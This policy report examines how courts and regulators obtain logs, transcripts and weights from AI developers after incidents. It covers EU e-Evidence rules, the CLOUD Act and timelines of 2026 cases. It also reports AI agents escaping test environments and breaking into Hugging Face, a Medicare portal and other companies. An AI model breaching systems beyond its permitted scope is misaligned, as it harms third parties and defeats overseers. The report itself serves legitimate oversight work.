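The EU's equivalent is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the e-Evidence Regulation. It lets an authority in one member state send an order directly to a service provider's establishment or representative in another. It has applied since 18 August 2026 and covers every member state except Denmark.

The provider normally has ten days to deliver the data, or eight hours from receipt in an emergency, as the official summary on EUR-Lex confirms. The regulation suggests leniency towards very small firms that miss the emergency deadline because they have no staff outside business hours, which implies that the eight hours run through nights and weekends. The deadline in an AI Office access decision might not, as the Friday example above showed.

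An emergency means an imminent threat to someone's life, physical integrity or safety. It also means a threat to critical infrastructure whose disruption would create such a danger, "including through serious harm" to basic supplies or the core functions of the state. Paying benefits is arguably a core function, so the attack in the opening example has a better chance of qualifying under this definition than under the American exception.

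The regulation also provides for a preservation order. The order lasts 60 days, can be extended once by 30 days, and continues if the authority confirms that it has issued a request for the data.

| Evidence at a cloud provider | Stored Communications Act | e-Evidence Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, type of service | Subpoena | Prosecutor or judge; in an emergency, approval can follow within 48 hours |
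| Chip allocation, job times, volume of network traffic | Court order or warrant; a subpoena for some items | Judge, in advance |
| Stored files, including transcripts and weights | Warrant in practice | Judge, in advance |

Police or another investigating authority may issue an order before getting approval only if it seeks account details or data needed solely to identify a user, or if it is a preservation order. They may do so only if they can't get approval in time and national law would allow them to do the same in a domestic case. They must then seek approval within 48 hours. If the judge or prosecutor refuses, they must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use. A judge must approve an order for transcripts before it is issued, so a state that wants transcripts within hours needs a judge on call.

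For job records and contents, the issuing authority must usually notify an authority in the provider's state. That authority can object if the data enjoy legal immunity or protection under press-freedom rules, if disclosure would manifestly breach a fundamental right, or if the case would try someone twice for the same offence. It can also object if the conduct isn't a crime in its own state, except for certain listed offences. In an ordinary case the provider waits up to ten days for this check. In an emergency it must deliver within eight hours without waiting, and the notified authority has 96 hours to object. If that authority objects, the investigators must delete the data or limit their use, but they may already have read the contents.

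### Limits of the European orders

The regulation applies only to criminal proceedings about a specific offence that has already happened. For job records and contents, the offence must normally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, but hacking offences committed through an information system qualify whatever the sentence. A judge deciding whether to grant emergency powers isn't conducting criminal proceedings, so she can't issue an order and would have to rely on a prosecutor who has opened a case. The prosecutor may hesitate to show her the transcript, because under the regulation's preamble authorities should use personal data obtained through an order only for purposes connected with crime.

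It is also uncertain how many AI services the regulation covers. A service that stores or processes users' data is covered only if storage is "a defining component" of it. Cloud hosting meets that test. A chatbot that saves conversations probably does too, while an API with zero data retention probably doesn't. The data must also relate to a service offered in the EU, which excludes most logs of a developer's internal agents.

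An order should normally go to the controller, the company that decides why and how to process the data. For transcripts on rented servers, that is usually the developer or the business running the agent. Investigators may go directly to the cloud provider if they can't identify the controller or if approaching it might harm the investigation, as it might if the developer is a suspect.

Delivery can also take longer than eight hours. If the provider says the order is incomplete or contains an obvious error, its duty to deliver pauses until the authority answers, which may take up to five days. If it refuses, the authority can ask the provider's home state to enforce the order, and that state has up to five working days to decide whether to recognise it. Fines can reach 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. The regulation doesn't require a provider to decrypt anything or collect new data, so an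 authority can't use an order to monitor an attack as it happens.

The EU e-Evidence system was unfinished when it started. Conventus Law's *EU e-Evidence day one is approaching* counts eleven member states with the necessary national laws in August 2026, six with drafts and ten with no public progress. The Commission has informally advised sending orders only to providers in states that are ready. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) warns that other authorities may still try to send orders to providers in states that are not, and adds that the computer system for sending orders was not yet operating. Houthoff doubts that authorities could formally submit orders without that system. But the regulation expressly allows other means during the transition, so Conventus Law is probably right that the deadlines already apply between states that are ready.

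Model weights would have to be sent another way in any case. According to Bird & Bird's *eEvidence-Richtlinie*, the system can carry at most 25 megabytes at a time, so a one-terabyte model would need 40,000 transmissions. The regulation allows investigators and providers to use other means for large files.

### The Data Act's emergency rules

The EU's Data Act gives public bodies a separate power to request data from companies in cases of "exceptional need". This power has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers both public emergencies and some non-emergency public tasks, according to Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?* The Act's definition of a public emergency includes a major cybersecurity incident. The public body must show that it can't get the data in time by other means. A company has five working days to refuse an emergency request or seek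 to narrow it. If the company is in another member state, the public body must first notify an authority there.

A government could use the power to ask a cloud provider for chip allocations and network volumes, which may show how far an attack has spread. The power would be much less useful for checking the government's own claim that there is an emergency. The Act requires the authorities to have already determined or officially declared the emergency under the relevant procedures, but in the benefits case the judge needs the evidence before she can decide whether there is one. The emergency rules also exclude requests made to investigate or prosecute criminal or administrative offences.

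The EU may soon narrow these rules. In its Digital Omnibus package, the Commission has proposed limiting the power almost entirely to genuine public emergencies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*. That article describes the existing regime as covering data from connected devices, but the Act's emergency rules cover any private-sector data. Tar (2026), in *EU Data Act overhaul narrows data requests, clarifies GDPR oversight*, reports that a compromise text of 29 May would tighten the provisions on emergency requests. The changes were still a proposal in July 2026, separate from the AI Act amendments adopted that month, so the 2025 rules remained in force.

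### American plans to identify cloud customers

Account records help an investigator only if the name on the account is real. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes similar to those in other industries.

The proposal would also have required a provider to report to the department when it knew of a transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, which the department could infer from wilful blindness. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked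 that providers be allowed to rely on what customers certified about their models. That is understandable, since a provider often can't see what a job is for, but a customer using stolen credentials would readily sign a false certificate.

No final version of the rule is publicly known. A March 2025 copy of the AGORA policy database's entry, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), still listed it as a proposal. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* traces the rule to Executive Order 13984 of January 2021 and parts of Biden's AI order, number 14110. Trump revoked the AI order, which removed the basis for the reports on training. The identity checks rest on the earlier order, so the Commerce Department could probably still finalize them. In March 2026 the department withdrew a different draft rule,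 on AI chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Even a finished rule would have done little about a runaway agent. The reports covered training, not the much smaller jobs that agents run on, and the identity checks covered only foreign customers. The checks would mainly have given investigators a verified name to put on an order.

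### When the evidence is abroad

The U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* requires a provider to preserve and disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control," whether the data are inside or outside the United States. Congress added this provision in 2018 through the CLOUD Act, reversing the result of a 2016 appeals court ruling that had let Microsoft refuse an American warrant for emails stored in Dublin.

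The CLOUD Act also allows the United States to make agreements that let foreign governments send orders directly to American providers. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements. The EU has been negotiating one since 2019, but none is publicly known to be in force. Without one, the Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to European authorities. The Act's emergency exception may not help, because it covers disclosure to a "governmental entity", which the Act defines as an American one. The same definition makes other customer records easier to share, because the ban on giving them to a governmental entity doesn't cover foreign authorities.

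European law can stop providers from complying with foreign orders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) recognises a foreign order for personal data only if it rests on an international agreement, although other grounds for a transfer may exist. The Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU, which could include model weights, where that access would conflict with EU or member-state law. A provider holding a model in a Frankfurt data centre might therefore receive an American warrant that it can't obey without breaking European law.

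When a US order conflicts with foreign law, the CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to ask a court to cancel or change the order. This procedure applies only to orders for the contents of communications, only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and only if the foreign state has a CLOUD Act agreement. A provider relying on the law of an EU member state would have to use older principles of comity, under which courts weigh the interests of both states.

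The AI Act makes it easier to serve demands on foreign developers. Before a developer outside the EU puts a general-purpose model on the European market, it must appoint an authorised representative there, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. The AI Office can then address the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer. But the representative only has to keep the model's technical documentation, not its logs, so a law firm that holds nothing else could fill the role. The e-Evidence rules are stricter. According to Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026), they require a provider's representative to have the authority and resources to carry out orders, and both the provider and the representative can be liable for a failure.

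### A German order for logs in Singapore

Suppose an agent attacks Germany's benefits system. The police trace it to an American developer's service, which hosts customers' agents and saves their sessions on servers in Singapore. The developer's e-Evidence representative is in Ireland. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) notes that vast amounts of data held in Ireland by large technology companies are relevant to investigations across the EU. Germany and Ireland have both passed the necessary laws.

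At 21:00 on Tuesday the police send the representative a preservation order and a demand for the customer's account details. If German law lets the police do this without a judge in a domestic emergency, they have until 21:00 on Thursday to seek approval. A judge then signs an order for the transcripts and job records, and the order reaches the representative and the Irish authority at midnight on Tuesday night. The developer has until 08:00 on Wednesday to deliver, and Ireland has until midnight on Saturday night to object.

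Under the regulation, the developer can't refuse merely because the servers are in Singapore. It sends the account details and job records, which American law lets it share with a foreign authority, but objects that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to disclose the transcripts. Conventus Law identifies American disclosure limits as the most common conflict in practice.

If the German authority still wants the transcripts, it must ask a German court to review the order. The court weighs factors such as the interests behind the American law, the seriousness of the offence and each country's connection to the case. The order is suspended until the court rules, even in an emergency, and the regulation sets no deadline. The developer must preserve the data, but the authority may not see it for weeks.

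A formal request for legal assistance between the two governments would probably take months. The customer's consent would be much quicker, because the American Act allows disclosure if the customer agrees. This could work for a legitimate business whose agent went wrong or whose account someone stole. If the customer is a suspect or can't be found, the German police could ask the FBI to open its own investigation and get an American warrant. The CLOUD Act would extend that warrant to the servers in Singapore, and the FBI could then share the transcripts. If lives were in danger, the developer could also voluntarily give the transcripts to the FBI on the first night.

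The obstacles change if the attacker was the developer's own internal agent. The Stored Communications Act wouldn't forbid disclosure, because the transcripts wouldn't belong to an outside customer. But the German judge couldn't use the e-Evidence Regulation to demand them from the developer, because they wouldn't relate to a service offered in the EU. If the model was on the European market, the AI Office could request the transcripts under Article 91 to check the developer's compliance. If it was an unreleased prototype, the German police would again depend on the FBI or on the developer's willingness to help.

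## How long did authorities wait for evidence after the 2026 incidents?

Alabama's attorney general made the first publicly known binding demand for evidence about the Hugging Face break-in on 20 August 2026, 38 days after the attack ended. By 4 December, 144 days after the attack ended, no authority had publicly confirmed receiving the complete logs, the weights or direct access to the unreleased model. OpenAI may have given members of Congress some logs after 49 days, but accounts of its reply conflict. In the Medicare case, the Australian agency didn't hear of the breach for 83 days.

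### The Hugging Face timeline

Days in the table run from 13 July, the last day of the attack. A demand counts as binding if the recipient has a legal duty to respond, even if the authority would need a court to enforce it.

| Day | Date | Event or demand | Binding? | Publicly known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | – | – |
| 8 | 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible, having already briefed the Commission | – | – |
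| 21 | 3 August | Attorneys general of 15 states ask OpenAI to preserve records | No | None |
| 28 | 10 August | House Democrats question OpenAI and Anthropic; they want OpenAI's incident logs by 24 August | No | Some logs on day 49, or none, depending on the account |
| 38 | 20 August | Alabama demands documents and answers from OpenAI by 14 September | Yes | None |
| 42–44 | 24–26 August | Commission asks leading developers about their security practices | Yes | Commission reviewing replies on day 90 |
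| 58 | 9 September | Senator Hawley asks OpenAI 16 questions and requests documents by 1 October | No | None |
| 50–79 | September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | Yes | State complains on day 126 of unanswered questions |
| 80–110 | October | Commission asks OpenAI and Anthropic about the breaches | Yes, if sent under Article 91 | Commission assessing both replies on day 144 |
| 93 | 14 October | FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Yes | None |
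| 126 | 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Lawsuit | Pending |
| 144 | 4 December | Bloomberg reports that the Commission plans formal proceedings | Not yet open | – |

### The first three weeks

Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it made the breach public on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI named its own models as the source five days later. Until then, an investigator relying on the public accounts would not have known which developer to serve with a legal demand.

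The Commission learned of the incidents slightly before the public did. On 31 July its officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately before disclosing their incidents, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic had announced the previous day that some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during security tests. The officials described briefings but did not mention receiving records, and said they would see whether they needed to follow up more formally. They couldn't yet compel an answer, because the Commission's powers began only on 2 August, 20 days after the attack.

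On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts from other states wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve 11 kinds of material, including everything about the intrusion, its discovery, the unreleased model and earlier break-ins by OpenAI's agents, but they didn't ask it to hand anything over. They also asked it to stop the kind of hacking evaluation that had led to the attack.

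The letter had some legal force, although it wasn't a preservation order. In it, the attorneys general warned of spoliation sanctions, which are penalties a court can impose on a party that destroys evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit. After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. The letter came too late to protect any records the company had deleted during the first three weeks, and no public source shows whether it deleted any.

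### What Congress asked for

House Democrats sent their letters on 10 August, with 29 signatures on the one to OpenAI and 22 on the one to Anthropic. They asked how the agents had escaped, how OpenAI had monitored them and what protocols Anthropic had since introduced (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). They were in the minority party, so they couldn't issue a subpoena on their own.

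According to Mother Jones, OpenAI missed the 24 August deadline for its internal incident logs and provided only some of them on 31 August. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) dates the company's letter to 2 September and reports that it came without the logs from the breach. Greg Casar, one of the two representatives who led the request, wrote back to Altman at about that time, so 2 September may be the date of his reply rather than of OpenAI's letter. The disagreement about the logs is harder to resolve because neither account describes what the company sent.

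By then OpenAI had published its own technical report and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, review the incident. But Casar told Altman that "six days of supervised access is not public release", and pointed out that the reviewers couldn't rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. According to Mother Jones, he asked why the company had continued testing after it saw signs of rogue activity, and asked it to disclose every incident since its founding in which agents had compromised test environments or outside systems. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) noted that he also complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its report.

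No reply from OpenAI to Hawley is publicly known. The company may have replied privately, but it had no legal duty to do so. Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, the day before his deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, called there for more public disclosure of incidents. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

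### The Alabama, California and FTC demands

Seventeen days after Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, signed the preservation letter, his office made much of it binding in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). Several of the subpoena's 16 requests repeat the letter almost word for word. The subpoena required OpenAI to produce all documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it, name the staff involved, identify every system and credential the agents had used, and describe its safety measures. OpenAI also had to stop destroying relevant records and identify anyone responsible for destroying records that no longer existed.

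One request in the subpoena covers all materials relating to the "pre-release AI model", which, read literally, includes the weights. The subpoena's definition of a document also comes partly from the federal rules of evidence, under which a writing can consist of numbers. OpenAI could object that a request this broad is unreasonable or endangers trade secrets. The office seems to have had mainly ordinary business records in mind, since its production instructions call for page images on CD-ROM, DVD or an external hard drive.

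The Alabama Attorney General's office sent OpenAI the subpoena by certified mail and gave it until 10:00 on 14 September, 25 days after issue, to respond. The office said in a press release that it was investigating possible breaches of the state's consumer protection laws (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). On the day of the release, OpenAI told CNN that it would share a technical report with the relevant authorities once it had completed its review. That report would provide much less than the documents Alabama had demanded. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI produced those documents, objected or negotiated more time.

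California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation later, in early September, although his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, and announced it on 1 October, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*.

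Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office said it didn't know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions". OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had engaged constructively with the office to share information, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both statements could be true if OpenAI answered some questions but not others. The public accounts don't identify the unanswered questions or confirm that they were the ones in the subpoena.

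The complaint alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to its practices and make it give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. The lawsuit gives the state another way to get evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other and ask the judge to enforce the demand. Bonta counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents, so the state will probably ask for much more than the July logs.

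The FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, 93 days after the attack. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the demands cover safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and that the agency also planned to subpoena third parties. Those subpoenas could eventually produce records to compare with the developers' own. The FTC had begun its investigation in the summer and declined to comment further. Neither the return date nor any reply is public.

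### The Commission's two rounds of requests

The Commission first used its powers under the AI Act between 24 and 26 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI developers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in an interview that Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* published on Wednesday 26 August, and said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* instead gives the date as Saturday 29 August. That date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes.

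These first requests were about general practices. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. She didn't mention logs from the July attack. She said some providers hadn't received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore not have received one.

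Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Euractiv and Mondaq give that number for a separate set of requests about copyright, so the number of safety replies is uncertain.

The first EU requests known to concern the break-ins themselves came in October. According to Bloomberg, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of the breaches, including whether any organisations in the EU had been affected. A spokesperson confirmed in December that both companies had replied and that the Commission was assessing the answers. The date of the replies is not public, and it is unclear whether they included transcripts.

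Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. They suggested the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. On that theory, the Commission could pursue the companies despite the dispute over the Act's research exemption.

### Did any authority get the model?

No authority is publicly known to have received the weights of either model involved in the Hugging Face attack, or direct access to the unreleased one, for an investigation. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market, so officials could have queried it as customers. But this would have reconstructed the attack poorly, because OpenAI had run its test without the production classifiers, the filters that stop released models from pursuing dangerous hacking.

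The Commission may also have lacked a place to run the weights. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) cited a report by the German outlet Heise that the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

The largest gap in the public record concerns criminal investigators. The attorneys general wrote that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI before OpenAI had identified its own models as the cause. The FBI could have obtained logs within days, through a warrant, a grand jury subpoena or OpenAI's consent, without anyone outside the investigation knowing. The 38 days before Alabama's subpoena are therefore the wait for the first known binding demand, and someone in government may have seen usable evidence much earlier. If so, that evidence apparently didn't reach Bonta's office,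 which was still complaining in November about how little it knew.

### The Medicare timeline

The delays in Australia came mostly before any authority could act. The days in this table run from the break-in itself.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 June | OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare statistics portal |
| 54 | 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
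| 83 | 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 92 | 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 104–134 | October | A parliamentary hearing examines the breach |

Services Australia could itself confirm the flaw in its portal, but only OpenAI's records could show why the agent had broken in. It isn't publicly known whether any Australian authority demanded those records, and none is known to have received the agent's transcript.

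### How much of the delay came from the law?

In the Hugging Face case, most of the wait came after OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility. The next table divides the time before each binding demand into three parts, leaving out the time OpenAI then had to answer.

| Demand | Days before OpenAI's disclosure | Further days without legal power | Days with power before the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
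| Alabama subpoena | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| California subpoena | 8 | 0 | 42–71 |
| FTC demands | 8 | 0 | 85 |
| Commission, August requests | 8 | 12 | 22–24 |
| Commission, October requests | 8 | 12 | 60–90 |

The states already knew how to compel answers from OpenAI. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served the company with a subpoena on 12 June, a month before the attack, on behalf of 42 states as part of an investigation into ChatGPT. By 3 August, 15 attorneys general had also put their questions about the break-in in writing. Alabama could have sent its subpoena that day instead of only asking OpenAI to preserve evidence. With the same 25 days to respond, OpenAI's answer would have been due on 28 August, 17 days sooner than the actual deadline.

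Some of the time in the last column was useful. Lawyers need to establish which laws an incident may have broken, and the FTC had to find a connection to consumer protection. Waiting for OpenAI's technical report of 26 August may also have helped California and the FTC ask more precise questions. But an authority can demand the logs first and add questions later, as Alabama did by requiring OpenAI to supplement its first answer with any new material.

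The European Commission's delay is harder to classify. Before its powers took effect, it had described technical compliance dialogues with providers as a "first tool of choice". Legal doubt may have encouraged this cooperative approach. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because they exempt testing before release. A clearer law might have led the Commission to send its October requests sooner, but in August Article 91 already allowed it to ask about the safety of released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

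As a subcommittee chair, Hawley had a stronger position than the House Democrats and could have sought a subpoena after OpenAI's deadline passed. Several Democrats at his hearing also wanted more disclosure, so he could plausibly have got any agreement he needed from them. He is not publicly known to have sought a subpoena.

A stricter reporting law would have done little to speed up notice of the Hugging Face attack. Even if SB 53 had covered the attack, its 15-day deadline would have fallen before OpenAI's public statement only if the company had discovered its role by 6 July, before the attack began. In the Medicare case, a 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, but only better monitoring by OpenAI or Services Australia could have shortened the 54 days before 12 August.

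## How do other inspection regimes get evidence within hours?

Authorities in several other fields can get evidence much sooner than authorities did after the Hugging Face break-in. The table compares American air-accident investigation, American nuclear oversight, EU competition inspections and two kinds of international weapons inspection. These regimes give between zero and 24 hours' notice, although some have worked much more slowly in practice.

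| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Notice before entry | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air accidents (US) | A transportation accident | The law itself; any investigator with credentials can act | None | Court order; modest civil penalties; prison for hiding wreckage |
| Nuclear plants (US) | None for resident inspectors; listed events for urgent notices | Rules that bind every licensed plant | None | Daily fines; suspension or loss of the licence |
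| Competition law (EU) | Suspected price-fixing or abuse of market power | The Commission, after consulting the national authority | None to the company | Up to 1% of annual turnover, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day; police help with entry |
| Nuclear safeguards (Additional Protocol) | A check for undeclared material, or an unanswered question | The International Atomic Energy Agency | 24 hours, or 2 hours in some cases | No fine; possible referral to the UN Security Council |
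| Chemical weapons (challenge inspection) | Another member state's request | Automatic, unless the treaty's Executive Council votes to stop it | 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | No fine; member states decide on a response |

### Air accidents

The National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site without a new order for each crash. Under the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies*, any Board officer or employee who shows credentials and a written notice of authority can enter the property where an accident happened or where the wreckage lies, and do "anything necessary to conduct an investigation". During reasonable hours, they can also inspect related facilities and records elsewhere, including electronic records.

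From the moment of an accident, anyone holding the aircraft must preserve it and the property on board, and may move them only as the Board's regulations allow. The Board alone decides who tests a part, how they test it and who may watch.

In May 2024, Congress let the Board require operators, manufacturers, suppliers and parent companies to hand over recorders and recorded information. They must supply, without undue delay, whatever the Board needs to read and interpret a recording. They must also provide the design data it needs to run its own simulations of the accident.

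The accident on Alaska Airlines flight 1282 shows that these powers can give investigators access to physical evidence within a day, but can't recover a recording that has already been overwritten. On the evening of 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The Board's investigators reached Portland the next day and could examine the aircraft. But the cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the blowout.

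Evidence from the factory took longer. The investigators wanted to know who had opened and refitted the panel, but Boeing could find no record of the work. On 6 March, 61 days after the accident, the Board's chair told a Senate committee that Boeing still hadn't named everyone on the team that handled doors. Boeing supplied the full list that day and said it had provided some names earlier. With its strong powers, the Board got an aircraft within a day, but it couldn't recover a lost recording or a work record that nobody had made. Congress addressed the problem of lost recordings in its 2024 law by requiring new airliners to carry voice recorders that keep 25 hours of audio.

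### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations full-time inspectors at nuclear power plants, with at least two at most sites. Federal rules require the operator to give these resident inspectors an office and the same immediate access as regular employees. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. An inspector can therefore walk into the control room and read its logs without a written order.

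The operator must also report certain events within hours, whether or not an inspector is present. Under the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, it must notify the NRC's operations centre within one hour of declaring an emergency. In all but the lowest class of emergency, it must also switch on a data link from the plant's computers to the NRC within that hour. Less serious events have deadlines of one, four or eight hours:

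- One hour: the staff depart from the plant's operating limits, as the rules allow them to do in an emergency.
- Four hours: the reactor's protection system shuts it down unexpectedly, or a health, safety or environmental event occurs for which the company plans a news release or a notice to another agency.
- Eight hours: the plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, or a fault could have prevented equipment from shutting the reactor down safely.

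The news-release trigger would be easy to copy for AI, and would make a regulator less likely to learn of an incident from the press. While an event continues, the operator must also report at once any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood", and keep a line open to the NRC if asked. Under a similar duty, an AI developer couldn't delay reporting until it had explained its agent's behaviour. The NRC says the immediate reports are partly meant to give it timely and accurate information when public concern is high, which a judge or committee checking an alleged AI emergency also needs.

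Three Mile Island, the plant in Pennsylvania that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979, had no such arrangements. The accident began at about 04:00 on 28 March, but the operators didn't declare an emergency until just before 07:00. Their call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, which couldn't find the duty officer because he was on his way to work. The NRC learned of the accident when the office opened at 07:45, and its first inspectors reached the plant shortly after 10:00.

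An operator today would reach a centre staffed around the clock. But the 1979 notice would have met today's deadlines. The one-hour deadline starts only when an emergency is declared, and the four-hour deadline for reporting the automatic shutdown would have expired at about 08:00, 15 minutes after the NRC was told. The greater improvement is that inspectors now work at the site and know the plant, although they might have been at home at four in the morning.

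### EU competition inspections

The European Commission can search companies without warning when it suspects a breach of competition law. Article 20 of Regulation 1/2003 lets its inspectors enter any business premises, examine and copy records on any medium, seal rooms, and question staff about the subject of the inspection. If a company resists, national authorities must help the inspectors, but must first get a judge's approval if national law requires it. To search a private home, the Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that relevant records are there and advance approval from a national judge.

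According to the European Commission's *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2021), inspectors on arrival hand over the decision ordering the inspection, occupy offices and allow only a short delay for the company to consult its lawyers. They can search servers, laptops, cloud services and any private phones on the premises that staff use for work. They can also make exact copies of data, including deleted files they have recovered.

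The inspectors can require the company's engineers to run commands, block user accounts, disconnect computers, provide administrator access and turn on a "litigation hold", which stops deletion. On request, the company must provide log files showing how its staff carried out these instructions. It must preserve the available evidence from the moment it receives the decision, and even negligent deletion may count as obstruction.

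A company with annual turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €200 million for refusing an inspection, plus up to €2.7 million for each further day. The AI Office has no express power to impose daily penalties over models.

In November 2009 the Commission inspected the Czech energy group EPH. On the first day its inspectors had several email accounts blocked so that nobody else could open them. On the second day they found that someone had changed the password to one account, which gave its owner access again. On the third day they found that an employee had asked the IT department to divert messages away from blocked accounts. The Commission fined EPH and a related company €2.5 million in March 2012. The inspectors found the interference within two days because they were on site, and a written request for emails might never have exposed it.

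These inspections can deliver evidence on the first day because the Commission has usually spent weeks or months beforehand choosing the premises, the people and the search terms. An AI regulator responding to an attack in progress would have to prepare in hours, and could do so only if it already knew how the developer stored its logs.

The EU has also extended this kind of inspection to software. Under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, the Commission can require a company to give access to its IT systems and algorithms and to explain them, according to Hannes Snellman's *Investigative, enforcement and monitoring powers*. The Commission can also bring outside auditors or experts. These powers resemble the ones the AI Office received in July 2026 over certain AI systems, but they apply to the platforms' duties under the Digital Markets Act, not to AI incidents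 in general.

### Short-notice weapons inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't secretly use nuclear material for weapons. States choose whether to join its Additional Protocol, which is binding once in force. According to the IAEA, it was in force for 141 states in March 2023. Under the protocol, inspectors can visit a place to confirm that it has no undeclared nuclear material or to resolve an inconsistency in what the state has told them. These visits are called "complementary access".

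The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under an Additional Protocol. The notice falls to two hours for a place on a nuclear site when inspectors combine the visit with certain other inspections, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* says the agency may give even less notice in exceptional circumstances. The shorter notice works because inspectors are already in the country and often at the site.

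States have to do much of the preparation in advance. They declare their nuclear research and their manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, so inspectors can compare what they find with an earlier statement. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* also lists multiple-entry visas and a simpler procedure for approving inspectors. Without these, inspectors who need to give only 24 hours' notice could still have to wait three weeks for a visa. Domestic law also matters. The American statute on these inspections, in Counsel Stack's online copy, provides for warrants and requires a separate notice for each visit.

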